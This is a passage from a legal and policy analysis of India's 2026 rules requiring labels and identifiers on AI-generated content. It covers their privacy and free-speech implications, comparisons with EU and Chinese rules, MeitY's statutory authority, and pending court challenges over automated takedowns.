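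MeitY exempts blurred faces but states no equivalent exemption for a whistleblower who disguises her voice with AI. A robotic distortion probably falls outside the definition because nobody would take it for a natural voice. A convincing replacement voice might fall within it, so the more convincing disguise is more likely to need an identifier. If she used an online service, that service may hold her account details and the original recording. Her employer would struggle to show that it was the victim of a false depiction, but an agency could still ask for the records.

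A whistleblower can avoid being traced by running an open-weight model on her own computer, or by letting a newspaper alter her voice under its own account. Both require advice that many sources won't have. The rule could therefore seriously harm careless whistleblowers while having little effect on careful ones.

The victim of an intimate deepfake has the strongest claim to have its creator traced. She can ask a platform to take the image down, which it must do within two hours, but removing it doesn't show who made it, and the person who posted it may only have forwarded it. If the image still carries an identifier, she or the police can ask the company behind the tool about the account that made it.

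Her difficulties led the Madras High Court to order the ministry in July 2025 to set out what a victim should do. MeitY responded with its *Standard Operating Procedure to curtail dissemination of Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) content* (2025). She may have no money for a lawsuit and little faith in the police, so telling her to get a court order is a weak answer unless courts can act within days.

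However, direct disclosure can expose the wrong person, because the account may be shared or stolen, or a forger may have copied the mark from another file. Once an angry family has a name, the disclosure can't be undone. A fast court procedure, with the company preserving its logs in the meantime, would give her most of what she needs without letting a false complainant use the same clause against the satirist.

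### The dispute over the first originator

India has already debated whether messages should be traceable. Rule 4(2) of the 2021 IT Rules requires large messaging services to be able to identify the first originator of a message in India. A court or an authorised official can order them to do so only for listed serious offences, such as threats to national security or sexual abuse of children. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* notes that they cannot issue such an order if a less intrusive method would identify the person.

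WhatsApp, which can't read its users' encrypted messages, sued in the Delhi High Court in May 2021. It argued that it can't know in advance which message an investigator will ask about, so it would have to make every message traceable. Two years earlier, V. Kamakoti, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, had suggested attaching the originator's details to messages as people forward them. Manoj Prabhakaran of IIT Bombay replied that criminals could falsify the details with a modified app. In April 2024, WhatsApp's lawyer told the court that the service would leave India if it had to break its encryption.

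The case still appears to be undecided. In March 2024, the Supreme Court moved challenges to the 2021 rules from other high courts to the Delhi High Court, and IFF described them as pending there two years later. In April 2026, Amnesty International (2026) listed WhatsApp's suit among the cases about the rules.

An AI identifier avoids the encryption problem because the tool adds it before anyone sends the file. Whoever receives the file can pass it to the police with the identifier still inside, and WhatsApp doesn't have to read any messages. But the identifier leads to the maker of the file, who may not be the person who first sent it. It also covers only synthetic content, while rule 4(2) covers any message.

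The older rule restricts tracing to certain crimes, requires an order, and makes investigators try less intrusive methods first. The 2026 disclosure clause lacks these safeguards and leaves them to "applicable law". Critics thought even the older rule's protections were inadequate, so the newer clause is harder to defend.

### What the EU and China require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The mark doesn't have to identify the tool or the user. People and organisations that publish deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial, unless the use is purely personal. Satire and art need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. *Deepfakes to be labelled as per new EU policy on artificial intelligence* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes the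 purpose as preventing disinformation.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, gave systems already on the market an extra four months, which ended on 2 December 2026. Its longer postponements, to December 2027 and August 2028, concern high-risk AI systems and don't affect Article 50.

A voluntary code of practice provides the technical details. Under drafts of the code, companies would combine signed metadata with a hidden watermark. Because such signatures name the company, a European file may in practice identify its tool as clearly as an Indian file does.

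China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go further. An AI service must state in a file's metadata that the content is synthetic, and include the service's name or code and a reference number for the content. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out these fields and adds others for the platform that distributes the file and that platform's own reference number. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must first have the user accept responsibility for labelling it, and then keep logs of the request for at least six months.

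| | India | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mark must reveal | That the content is synthetic, and which computer resource made or changed it | That the content is artificial | That the content is synthetic, which service made it, and a reference number |
| Who must add it | Services offering tools for synthetic content; large platforms add a label | Providers of the AI system; publishers of deepfakes add a disclosure | The AI service; platforms add their own details |
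| Whether users may remove it | Services may not enable removal, but the rules don't directly forbid users to do it | The Act doesn't forbid it; drafts of the code asked providers to do so in their terms | Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide it |

Chinese metadata doesn't have to contain the user's name either. But separate rules from 2022 require these services to verify their users' real identities, so one search of the company's records can link a reference number to a verified person. India could reach nearly the same result without changing its identifier clause if companies gave each file its own code and the government required them to keep the matching logs and verify their users.

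## Whether the ministry has the legal power to require identifiers

MeitY created the identifier duty by amending rules under the Information Technology Act, 2000, rather than through a new law passed by Parliament. A court could therefore strike the duty down if it found that the Act gives the ministry no such power, or that the duty violates the constitutional rights to free speech and privacy. The ministry's legal position is fairly strong when it requires social networks to label the content they carry, but weaker when it requires AI companies to mark what their own systems make.

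### Identifiers as a condition of safe harbour

Section 79 of the Act makes safe harbour depend on due diligence and on following "such other guidelines as the Central Government may prescribe". Section 87 lets the government make rules to carry out the Act, including rules that set those guidelines. Neither section mentions synthetic content or identifiers.

SFLC.in's *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021* argue that these powers don't cover AI generators. The Act defines an intermediary as someone who receives, stores or transmits a record on behalf of another person, or who provides a service with respect to that record. In SFLC.in's view, ChatGPT and Claude are not intermediaries because they generate content in response to prompts, and only Parliament can extend the powers to them, by amending the Act.

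The Act also defines an originator as someone who generates or sends an electronic message, and excludes intermediaries from this definition. Anand, Bhatnagar and Puranik argue in *Rethinking India’s Draft Rules For Synthetically Generated Content* that an AI system that generates content is closer to an originator than to an intermediary. They say the October 2025 draft went beyond the Act by placing an originator's duties on intermediaries. MeitY has since narrowed the definition of SGI, but their objection stands because the identifier duty still falls on tools that make content.

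MeitY's best defence is that it is only setting conditions for a benefit. Parliament made safe harbour conditional and left the government to write the guidelines. A company that dislikes identifiers can leave them out, give up its protection and defend itself in court as a publisher would. The condition is also reasonably related to the benefit, because it is fair to require a service that escapes liability for a harmful file to help people find out where the file came from. This argument works well when applied to a social network, which stores other people's posts and needs the protection every day.

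The threat of losing safe harbour works less well against a company that generates content. MeitY can set conditions for intermediaries, but it can't make a rule that treats a company as an intermediary if the Act doesn't. Safe harbour protects a service only against liability for third-party information, and a service that does more than provide access must not select or modify what it transmits. A company whose system generated an image may therefore have no safe harbour to lose, in which case threatening to withdraw it would not enforce the identifier duty.

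MeitY can draw some support from the phrase about providing a service "with respect to that record". A photo editor or voice-cloning service works on a file that the user supplies, and a court could reasonably call that a service with respect to the user's record. This reading is harder to apply to a system that makes a whole video from one line of text, although MeitY could argue that the prompt is the record. If that argument failed, the duty might bind editing tools but not generators, which would be a strange result for a rule prompted by deepfakes.

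The government has argued that a company's status depends on what it does with a particular piece of content. In September 2026, it questioned whether Meta is an intermediary for the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026). That position may help the government hold Meta responsible for illegal advertisements, but it also helps AI companies argue that the IT Rules don't apply to them. Parliament could settle the matter by adding AI generators to the Act or to the AI law now under discussion.

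### Is a mandatory label compelled speech?

Article 19(1)(a) of the Constitution protects freedom of speech, and forcing people to say something can violate it. But the Supreme Court has accepted some compulsory disclosures. Anand and colleagues cite *Union of India v. Motion Picture Association* and Justice Nagarathna's opinion in *Kaushal Kishor*, which allow the state to require statements that help people make informed decisions, such as ingredient lists on food and health warnings on cigarettes. The state may not force people to carry propaganda or a partisan view.

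An "AI-generated" notice is much closer to a list of ingredients than to propaganda. But Anand and colleagues say a compelled disclosure must also achieve its purpose and be no more restrictive than necessary. They think the constitutional case for labels weakens if people can easily strip them or if they don't change what viewers understand. A challenger could therefore cite the audits in which platforms missed most deepfakes. The government could reply that poor compliance is a reason to enforce the rule rather than abolish it, which is a fair answer for platforms that ignore marks but not for open-weight models.

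The comparison with cigarette warnings fits the hidden identifier less well, because viewers never see it and it informs only platforms and investigators. It also does not force anyone to display a message. A court might treat it as a technical standard, like a serial number, and consider objections to it on privacy grounds instead.

The government may restrict speech only on the grounds in Article 19(2), which include public order, decency, defamation and incitement to an offence, but not falsehood alone. In The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026), a law professor objects that the duties cover broad classes of synthetic media without requiring proof of harm. MeitY would have to explain how marking a harmless advertisement helps prevent fraud or defamation elsewhere. It could argue that viewers learn to rely on marks only if lawful content carries them too. This argument is plausible,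 but less convincing because many fakes are unmarked.

### Checking uploads before publication

In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that section 79 requires an intermediary to remove unlawful content only after a court order or government notification. The judges were concerned that companies receiving millions of complaints would otherwise have to decide which were legitimate.

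Anand and colleagues argue that rule 4(1A), on checking uploaders' declarations, will make large platforms screen everything to avoid liability. They say this is the proactive monitoring that *Shreya Singhal* did not require. The professor in The Week similarly calls the result a mixture of notice-and-takedown and continuous monitoring.

However, the Court was concerned with who decides whether content is unlawful, while the test in rule 4(1A) is whether it is synthetic. A platform can label a clip without judging whether it is lawful, and the clip stays online. The rule also treats a platform as having failed in its due diligence only if it acted "knowingly".

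The separate duty to stop users from making or sharing prohibited SGI raises a more serious conflict. To comply, a platform's filter has to decide whether a depiction of a real person is likely to deceive, which often depends on context. This is close to the kind of decision the Court did not want private companies to make. The identifier duty hardly raises this problem, because a tool can write a code into its own output without monitoring what people post.

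MeitY clarified that a platform does not breach section 79(2) by removing content in compliance with the rules. Otherwise, a platform might worry that filtering counts as selecting or modifying information, and that it could lose its safe harbour as a result. But a rule can't override the Act, so a court could still disagree with the ministry.

The February amendment also cut the deadline for obeying a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three, and the deadline for acting on some user complaints to as little as two. Removal orders still have to come from a court or the government, so the new deadline formally complies with *Shreya Singhal*. The law professor warns that three hours leaves little time to consider context or get legal advice, and that platforms may remove lawful posts to be safe.

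### Applying the privacy test to tools and creators

In *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine Supreme Court judges held that privacy is a fundamental right. An interference with it must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul added a requirement for procedural safeguards against abuse. In its 2018 judgment on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme, the Court also considered whether a less intrusive measure would work equally well.

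No court has yet applied this test to AI identifiers. The table shows the likely result for each kind, assuming a creator identifier is a code that directly reveals the user.

| Step | Tool identifier | Creator identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | The 2026 rules, if the Act authorises them | None at present |
| Legitimate aim | Likely to pass: preventing deception and tracing harmful fakes | Likely to pass for the same aims |
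| Connection to the aim | Reasonable for tools that comply | Stronger for finding offenders, but no better for informing viewers |
| Less intrusive option | A plain "AI-generated" mark would inform viewers but help investigators less | A tool identifier, with a court order for the company's records, would achieve most of the aim |
| Balance | Small intrusion if many users share the code | Large intrusion on every lawful user |
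| Safeguards | Needed mainly for access to the company's records | Hard to provide once anyone can read the code in a circulating file |

A creator identifier is most likely to fail because a less intrusive option is available, and MeitY's own rules are good evidence that one is. The government could argue that companies delete their logs or ignore Indian police, so putting the creator's identity in the file is more reliable. That would help in some investigations, but it would also remove the anonymity of everyone who made lawful content.

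Encryption would make a creator identifier easier to defend. A company could encrypt the user's identity in the file so that strangers couldn't read it, and release the key only when a judge ordered it. But the company would still have to identify every user in advance, including those no investigator would ever have reason to trace.

The tool identifier will probably pass the test if a court examines only the code. A challenger would ask the court to also examine what follows from it, including agencies' power to demand account records without a judge's approval and the clause on disclosing users' identities to victims. Those powers have much weaker safeguards than the test requires. A court could uphold the identifier and still require a judicial order before anyone uses it to find a person.

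### Could an advisory require an identifier?

MeitY asked for creator identifiers in March 2024 through an advisory, which is not law. The Act allows the government to "prescribe" guidelines for intermediaries, and defines that word as making rules. The government must publish rules in the official gazette and lay them before Parliament, but MeitY issued its advisories as letters to companies.

The government describes its advisories as "emphasizing" existing duties (Digital India, *Government has issued multiple advisories emphasizing the observance of due diligence obligations*). That is a good defence of an advisory that reminds platforms to remove impersonations, but not of one that asks for identifiers, because no rule on synthetic content required them in March 2024. Companies could contest such advisories or delay acting on them without a clearly defined legal consequence, according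 to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026).

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed a new rule 3(4) that would make compliance with its written advisories and similar directions part of an intermediary's due diligence. JSA (2026) describes this as turning reputational pressure into an express legal duty, since a company that ignored an advisory could lose its safe harbour.

MeitY called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural". The Global Network Initiative, a forum that works on technology and human rights, objects in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* that the proposal would erase the difference between a lawful order and an administrative preference. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the government to withdraw the whole draft.

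The draft does limit the ministry's directions, each of which would have to state its legal basis and scope and be consistent with the Act and the rules. JSA notes that companies could use Article 226, which lets high courts review government action, to challenge a direction that goes too far. But TaxGuru points out that no independent body would check a direction before it took effect. A company that disobeyed a direction while waiting for a judgment would also risk losing its safe harbour.

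If MeitY used the new rule to demand the user's name in every AI-generated file, a company could argue that this is inconsistent with the existing rules, which require a code only for the computer resource. MeitY could answer that the rules set a minimum and that an advisory may add to it. The company would have the better argument, because rule 3(4) is supposed to help carry out existing duties, and identifying the user would be a new one.

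A more basic objection is that if the Act requires the government to set guidelines by making rules, a rule that lets the ministry set them by letter may itself exceed the Act.

MeitY does not appear to have notified rule 3(4) by early December, either with the rest of the draft or separately, as an official had suggested to Hindustan Times in August. The ministry still uses advisories, though. On 2 December, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported a new one asking platforms to share government takedown notices with affected users. This advisory has the same doubtful legal force as those of 2024.

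### The cases now in court

No reported case appears to challenge the labelling and identifier duties directly. Two petitions in the Delhi High Court challenge a different part of the February 2026 amendment, rule 4(4). Under that rule, MeitY previously asked large platforms to "endeavour" to use automated tools, but it now requires them to use such tools to find and block content "exactly identical" to material they have already removed under official orders.

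LiveLaw, a legal news site, went to court after Instagram restricted two of its reels about Supreme Court proceedings. LiveLaw (2026) reports that on 19 November the court issued notice on the petition, asking the other parties to respond. Six days later Manu Jain, who runs social media for the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, filed the second petition. Jha reports in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* that Jain alleges Meta's systems used the name and photographs of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi to block posts, including a wedding invitation and birthday wishes.

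*India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, more than 130 times the 41,357 it restricted in the previous six months. Meta says the rise reflects automated detection of "100% identical copies", not more government orders, and that it is still refining the system.

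Meta's explanation could account for most of the increase, because one order can now lead to the removal of thousands of copies. Government figures that Sinha cites also support this explanation, because agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July, far fewer than the number of items Meta restricted. But it seems unlikely that wedding invitations and birthday wishes were all exact copies of content that officials had ordered Meta to remove. Jain's examples of possible errors in the system date from September to November, so they don't show how many of the 5.44 million restrictions were wrong. Meta opposed Jain's petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case to 18 January 2027.

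A ruling against rule 4(4) would leave the identifier duty in force, but it could affect how courts view rule 4(1A). Finding exact copies is one of the easier tasks for automated software, and much easier than recognising unmarked synthetic content. If Meta's system has made mistakes in finding exact copies, judges may be more cautious about making safe harbour depend on recognising synthetic content, although a wrong label does less damage than a wrongful block.

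Both sides can cite earlier rulings on the IT Rules. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an amendment that let the government set up a unit to identify false news about itself, LawChakra reports. In 2021 courts also temporarily suspended parts of the rules that applied a code of ethics to digital news publishers, though a temporary suspension is weaker authority than a final judgment. Human Rights Watch says the government had extended the rules to these publishers even though the Act did not include them, and SFLC.in makes a similar complaint about AI generators.

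In September 2025, the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to Sahyog, a government portal through which officials send takedown notices to platforms. X argued that section 79(3)(b), which removes safe harbour from a service that ignores official notice of unlawful content, does not let officials order blocking, and that they must use section 69A, which has stronger safeguards. X appealed, but on 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court halted that appeal and three related cases while it considers the government's request that it hear them itself, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*.

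The Supreme Court has also halted a Gujarat case in which the petitioner wants more regulation of deepfakes. The Karnataka and Bombay cases concern Sahyog and the rules on takedown notices, although Business Standard's *SC stays Gujarat HC proceedings on PIL seeking regulation of deepfakes* (2026) describes them, like the Gujarat case, as being about deepfakes.

If the Supreme Court decides that section 79 only grants immunity and doesn't let officials issue orders, critics of the identifier duty will have a stronger case. MeitY could still argue that identifiers are a condition of safe harbour, because the Act expressly allows it to prescribe guidelines for that purpose. A government victory would support a broad reading of section 79 but wouldn't settle whether a company that generates a video is an intermediary.
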